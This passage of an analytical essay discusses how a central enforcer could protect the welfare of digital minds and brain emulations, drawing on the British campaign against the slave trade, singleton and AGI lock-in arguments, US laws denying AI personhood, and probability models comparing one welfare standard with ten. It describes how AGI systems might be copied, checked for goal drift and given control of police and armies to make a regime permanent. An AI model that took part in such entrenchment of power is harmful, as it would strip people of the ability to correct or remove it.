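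British voters weren't willing to pay indefinitely. Until 1846 Britain taxed foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies, which after emancipation was in effect a tariff on slave-grown sugar. It cost consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then equalised the duties, and British sugar purchases funded the slave ships that Britain was still trying to intercept. Sugar production in Brazil and Cuba grew sharply, and slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 people a year, close to the record.

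The campaign lasted largely because of domestic politics. Its core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the established Church, who saw slavery as part of a wider corruption that endangered England's soul. After 1832 they made up about a fifth of the electorate and could often decide which party governed. A coalition protecting emulations might depend on a similar minority, and such minorities seem to be rare, since Kaufmann and Pape found no comparable effort by any other state. For comparison, rich countries gave 0.23 per cent of national product in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996.

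Other differences make the precedent less encouraging. West Indian sugar was worth about 4 per cent of Britain's national income in 1805, so Britain could lose most of that industry and remain the leading naval power. Emulated labour, by contrast, might make up most of an economy. Britain could also intercept slave ships at sea, whereas most overworked emulations would never leave the state that made them. Britain ended the slave trade, but slavery continued in Cuba until 1886 and in Brazil until 1888. Congress banned the import of slaves into the United States from 1808, but the country's enslaved population still more than tripled between 1810 and 1860 because enslaved people had children. A lax state could replace lost imports of emulations within hours by copying those it already had.

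*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, a critical reading of the campaign, concludes that liberals should use force sparingly, but that the alternatives are unlikely to be easy.

### Hegemon or singleton

Britain in 1850 was not a singleton, since it set no taxes in Brazil and gave way to states that could hurt it. It suspended its search agreement with France in 1845, after French public anger at British seizures. In 1858 it applied its warrants in Cuban waters, but withdrew because the American reaction was so hostile. The United States agreed to mutual searches only in 1862, during its civil war. So one strong state can impose a single rule on weaker ones without ruling the world, but rivals of its own size can refuse it.

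A state enforcing a welfare floor for emulations in this way would face the same limit. It could coerce a state as weak as Brazil was, but a nuclear-armed state with lax welfare rules could resist, as France and the United States could.

How long the enforcer could avoid becoming a singleton depends on growth rates. If economies doubled every few years and floors cost little, it could pressure a few defectors, as Britain did, and otherwise leave them alone. If a lax state could catch up within three years, the enforcer would have to stop that state from growing, and then stop the next one. A state that lets no other state approach its size already has the first of the two abilities in Bostrom's strict definition of a singleton, the ability to prevent any threat to its supremacy. Inspecting other states' computers would give it a good part of the second, as it would for the enforcers of a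 treaty.

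## Whether a central enforcer would lock in a mistaken standard

A power strong enough to protect every digital mind could also impose the same mistake on all of them. Bostrom admits that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent, but doesn't estimate how likely this is. Even a well-meaning world authority might adopt a welfare floor that covered the wrong minds or guarded against the wrong harms, and never discover the mistake.

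Governments already make bad laws and later repeal some of them. A central enforcer is a special danger only if it could make a rule much harder to repeal than any past government has.

### How a rule could become permanent

Lock-in here means fixing a rule or institution so firmly that later generations can't correct it. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to keep one fixed for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Their definition of lock-in is slightly wider, requiring only that an event greatly narrows the range of likely outcomes.

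In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill summarises what a dominant power would have to do to preserve a constitution.

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it.
2. Give that AGI control of the police and the army, or make their robots obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
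4. Restart the original version from time to time, to check that the working copies still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. Emulations could do this too. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a stored copy of an author's mind could answer questions that the written text can't because its authors never considered them.

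They also suggest letting several AI systems with different experience vote on difficult cases. If each of five systems independently had a 1 per cent chance of having drifted from its original rule, the chance that at least three had drifted would be about one in 100,000. But these methods would preserve a wrong rule just as well as a right one. If all five systems started with the same false belief about which minds can suffer, the vote would not reveal the error.

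Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a dominant institution could store its values and defend itself. They are less sure that it could stop its AI systems' goals from drifting, but they think success is more likely than not. They argue only that lock-in is feasible, and acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution they couldn't change later. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, the blogger Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the very long-term future.

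MacAskill thinks a government could make its power permanent gradually. Its leaders might first secure their power for 10 years, then use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Longer terms wouldn't be enough unless the risk of losing power also fell. If every term carried a 10 per cent risk, the leaders would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving the first five terms, or 310 years, and would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk halved with each term, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

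### Rulers without rivals

Caplan examines what usually brings such rulers down in a chapter on the worst kind of lock-in (Caplan 2008, *The totalitarian threat*). Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether totalitarian governments are inherently short-lived or have just been unlucky.

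In extracts posted as *What the Future Holds*, Caplan describes a dilemma for regimes that want to last, which need successors who still believe in them. A regime that isolates its successors from the outside world falls dangerously behind its rivals, but if it lets them see how other people live, they may lose their faith. According to Finnveden and colleagues, Caplan believes this happened to Soviet party members, who could see that people in freer societies were richer and happier.

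A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, and emulation could also solve the problem of succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

On Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He called the figure a guess and told readers not to lose sleep over it. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, also stresses that several unlikely steps would have to occur for this to happen. Succession may also matter less than Caplan thinks. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

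Caplan's argument applies only partly to a welfare floor. Comparison with rival states exposes mistakes that make a state poorer, but setting the floor too low makes a state richer. If one state allowed its emulations no rest and its neighbour guaranteed them sixteen hours of rest a day, visitors comparing the two economies would probably recommend the first state's law. Economic rivalry would therefore help correct a needlessly expensive floor, but it would make an inadequate one look successful.

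Other states could still help in ways that don't depend on wealth, by showing that well-treated emulations live better and by taking in those who leave. A Cato Institute essay argues that people harmed by a world government's policies couldn't "vote with their feet".

### Ways to get the standard wrong

An enforcer would first have to decide which systems to protect. Bostrom and Shulman report considerable disagreement about what makes a system conscious and what gives it moral status. They think a sufficiently detailed brain emulation would be conscious. They reject integrated information theory, a leading theory of consciousness, because it can assign a system almost any level of consciousness regardless of how its mind works. An enforcer that adopted this theory might conclude that an emulation felt nothing, even if it asked for rest.

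The enforcer could also protect systems that feel nothing. A rule based on appearances might cover a chatbot with an expressive face and miss what Bostrom and Shulman call a "spreadsheet agent", a system that works in important respects like a sentient animal but has no face or body to show it. If the enforcer had the resources to protect a million systems, and nine in ten of them felt nothing, only 100,000 minds would benefit.

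The enforcer might protect the right minds but guarantee them something that doesn't help them. An AI system made without human tastes may have no use for money, so a minimum wage would do nothing for it. A minimum wage also wouldn't prevent the torture Caplan predicts, and inspectors who checked only whether wages were paid would report full compliance even where torture occurred.

People who profit from emulations might also write the standard. Employers could ask for a law that counted any hour an emulation spent switched off as rest. A paused emulation experiences nothing, so it would feel as if one shift followed directly after another, and its employer could run another emulation on the same computer in the meantime.

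Letting everyone vote on the standard wouldn't necessarily prevent a mistaken one from being locked in. Bostrom and Shulman warn that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of voters. A firm that started with one loyal emulation and doubled the number every month would have about 17 million voters after two years. If they voted to fix the standard permanently, nobody could reverse that decision at a later election.

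### American laws on AI personhood

Some American states have already legislated on the status of digital minds. Idaho passed the first law against AI personhood in July 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review. The law also denies personhood to animals, natural features and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Fox News reports that Utah's law forbids courts and other public bodies to recognise AI as a legal person.

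More states may follow. In March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The bill's sponsor told reporters that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer (Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an EA Forum post, counts such bills in twelve states since 2022. It lists four as passed, including Tennessee's, but The Regulatory Review described Tennessee's as still pending in June 2026.

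According to the forum post, the sponsors' main motives are religious belief, child safety and keeping humans accountable for harm. Accountability is a reasonable concern, because a company shouldn't be able to avoid paying for an injury by blaming its software.

Denying personhood doesn't rule out a welfare floor. American states punish cruelty to animals without treating animals as persons, and they could do the same for emulations. Declaring that AI can't feel is more serious, because it removes the reason for having a floor. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient, and Missouri has considered a similar bill. Critics writing in News From The States object that Ohio's bill would rule on a question of metaphysics.

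Ohio's bill defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". On a plain reading, that includes an emulation of a human brain. The legislators were probably thinking of chatbots and might see an emulation of an Ohio resident differently, but the definition would apply to her until somebody changed it.

Such laws are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal, and an emulation denied protection in Idaho might find it elsewhere. The Regulatory Review therefore overstates the danger when it claims that every such law closes the question permanently. Both remedies might be missing under a world authority with an AGI-enforced constitution. The laws do show that a legislature can settle the question by a huge majority while the AI company Anthropic still calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain", as The Regulatory Review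 notes.

### One standard or ten

Suppose a single enforcer has a 70 per cent chance of choosing the right standard, and a wrong one protects nobody. The alternative is ten states that hold equal numbers of digital minds and choose independently, each with the same chance of being right.

| | One standard | Ten independent standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected share of minds protected | 70% | 70% |
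| Chance that nobody is protected | 30% | 0.0006% |
| Chance that at least half are protected | 70% | 95% |
| Chance that everyone is protected | 70% | 3% |

Someone who cared only about the expected number of protected minds would have no preference between the two arrangements. Someone who especially wanted to avoid total failure would choose ten standards, although some minds would then almost certainly go unprotected.

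The states would have to choose their theories independently for this to work, but legislators often copy one another. The bills in Ohio, Oklahoma and Missouri, for example, closely resemble each other. If there were an even chance that all ten states had adopted the same theory, the chance that nobody was protected would rise to 15 per cent. The single enforcer's chance of being right might also differ from 70 per cent. It could be higher if the enforcer consulted the world's best researchers, or lower if every employer in the world lobbied it.

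Ten standards have another possible advantage, because states that chose wrongly could learn from those that chose well. But states that chose well might also drop their floors to keep up with laxer neighbours. If both chances stay constant, then

long-run share of states protecting = chance of correcting ÷ (chance of correcting + chance of dropping)

| Chance per year that a wrong state corrects its standard | Chance per year that a right state drops its standard | Share protecting in the long run |
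| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5% | 80% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |

Separate states do better than the single standard's 70 per cent only if a state with a mistaken standard is more than 2.3 times as likely to correct it as a state with the right standard is to drop its floor.

This comparison is based on the number of states, so it understates the problem if lax states grow faster. In the earlier example, a lax economy's growth rate was 0.5 a year higher than a protecting one's. If the number of digital minds grew in line with output, three lax states that started with 30 per cent of them would have 54 per cent after two years and 84 per cent after five. A state with a 20 per cent chance of correcting its mistake each year takes five years on average to do so, and by then most digital minds would lack protection.

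A single enforcer can also learn, provided its standard has not been locked in, and it has no competitors pressing it to drop a good standard. Suppose its standard has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong at the start, and a wrong standard has only a 5 per cent chance of being corrected each year. The probability that the standard is wrong would then fall to 18 per cent after ten years and to about 2 per cent after fifty. With lock-in, it would stay at 30 per cent. A single standard is therefore much less dangerous if it can be changed, though an enforcer with no other standards to compare with its own might be slow to notice a mistake.

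### Looking inside private computers

Enforcing any standard requires finding out what is running on a computer. Bostrom and Shulman think society will have to govern what happens on any hardware that can run a digital mind, including by monitoring privately owned machines. They even consider monitoring private thought, because an advanced AI might create other minds inside its own and mistreat them.

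They suggest using digital inspectors that forget what they have seen, like those in Shulman's treaty scheme. An inspector would report only whether a crime was taking place, and its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked.

An inspector that answers only yes or no reveals little with each answer, but it still gives great power to whoever chooses the questions. An inspector that can search every computer for mistreated emulations can also search for people planning a protest. If officials could ask a series of questions, thirty answers would be enough to pick out one person among a billion. Publishing the inspector's code would help only if outsiders could confirm that officials were running that code and could safely complain when they weren't.

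Even a dominant institution that wanted only to stay in power would need some surveillance. Finnveden and colleagues think it might need only enough to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or escaping into space. Enforcing a welfare floor requires much closer inspection, because one unregistered computer could hold a mistreated emulation. If better cryptography made computers easier to hide, officials would have a reason to demand more access.

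*Singleton*, a forum post, predicts that a world government would reduce most large risks to humanity. The exception is the risk of a stable tyranny that uses mass surveillance, and an enforcer built to protect emulations would already have that surveillance.

Dividing the enforcer's powers might help prevent it from locking in a mistaken standard. One body could write the inspectors' questions, another could run the inspectors, and a court could decide what to do about the answers. Bostrom and Shulman similarly propose that several parts of society jointly supervise and control automated security forces. But this separation would offer little protection if one group could staff all three bodies with copies of a single loyal official.

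### Provisions for changing the rules

The simplest safeguard is to enforce very little, like the machine Bostrom describes, which would go almost unnoticed. If each provision of a constitution independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, three provisions have a 73 per cent chance of all being right, and ten have a 35 per cent chance. A short constitution could still go badly wrong if it forbade torture but defined emulations as things that can't be tortured.

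An expiry date would force the authorities to review a rule, but its effect depends on what happens if they can't agree on a new one. If a welfare floor lapsed by default, employers could get rid of it by blocking a vote. It would be safer to keep protections in force until someone repealed them, and to let only the exclusions expire. For example, a declaration that some kind of system can't feel might last five years, after which the system would be protected unless researchers had found good reason to renew the exclusion. Five years may still be too long in a fast-growing economy, since one that doubled every month would double sixty times before the review.

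A review of the standard would achieve little if nobody were left to disagree with it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a very cautious institution could shield its AI systems from any reasoning likely to change their values, even if this halted progress in philosophy. MacAskill worries that people could end moral progress without intending to. He cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it will stop in a society that designs its successors to share its values.

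A constitution could therefore require that some minds develop without official approval of their values, and give them computing time and the right to publish. They would need protection from deletion and prosecution. Some of them would presumably argue for abolishing the floor, and the enforcer would have to allow this while still stopping them from mistreating anyone.

Bostrom thinks a singleton need not ban novelty and experiment, because it could step in later if a development turned dangerous. It might let regions exceed the worldwide minimum in different ways and compare the results. Those regions would lose business to the others, which would press them to lower their standards, but a singleton could offset the loss by taxing the others. With ten regions of equal size, covering the extra cost of slow retirement in one would raise the other nine's hardware bills by about 1.4 per cent.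 Covering sixteen hours' rest a day would raise them by about 22 per cent.

All these safeguards depend on the enforcer allowing people to change it. An enforcer with the power to suppress dangerous developments could decide that a campaign to reform it is one of them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few its founders have endorsed, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The founders would still have to lock in rules about who may vote and whose reflection counts, and they could get those wrong. That is probably a smaller risk than locking in a complete theory of consciousness, because voters could correct a mistaken theory if the voting rules were sound.

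Bostrom and Shulman likewise advise against making too many specific permanent choices early. They worry most about changes that remove the will to reverse them. An enforcer could make such a change by altering its citizens instead of its laws. If makers trained emulations to approve of the floor, those emulations would never ask for a better one.

### How competition can lock in an outcome

Even without a singleton, some outcomes could become permanent. Bostrom and Shulman expect unregulated competition to override the wishes of existing governments and voters in favour of whatever reproduces fastest in the short run. If competition eventually replaced conscious workers with unconscious ones, as Bostrom fears, nobody would be left who cared enough to reverse the change.

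Individual states could also lock in their own mistakes. MacAskill notes that a country could use AGI to enforce a permanent constitution within its own borders, and that two countries could bind themselves to a permanent treaty. If the ten states in the comparison above made their standards permanent as soon as they chose them, they would never correct any mistakes in them.

A strong defensive advantage might make such mistakes harder to undo, because no outsider could force a state to change. MacAskill thinks that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first may keep them indefinitely. Allocating them first come, first served would favour the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. If those groups were lax states that had outgrown their neighbours, then without anyone having voted for it, most of the digital minds that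 ever lived might have no floor.

Finnveden and colleagues count it as lock-in if many independent groups send out settlers in different directions, because worldwide coordination might then become impossible for good. Until that happens, a divided world could still form a singleton, but a singleton could divide again only if whoever controlled it agreed.

The risk of locking in a mistaken standard is a reason to delay creating a central enforcer while states test different standards. How long they can wait depends on how fast economies with lax standards grow. If those economies took decades to pull ahead, researchers could improve their theories of consciousness and see how several kinds of floor worked in practice. If the lax economies took less than three years, as in the worked example, states would have to choose a standard before learning much about any of them.
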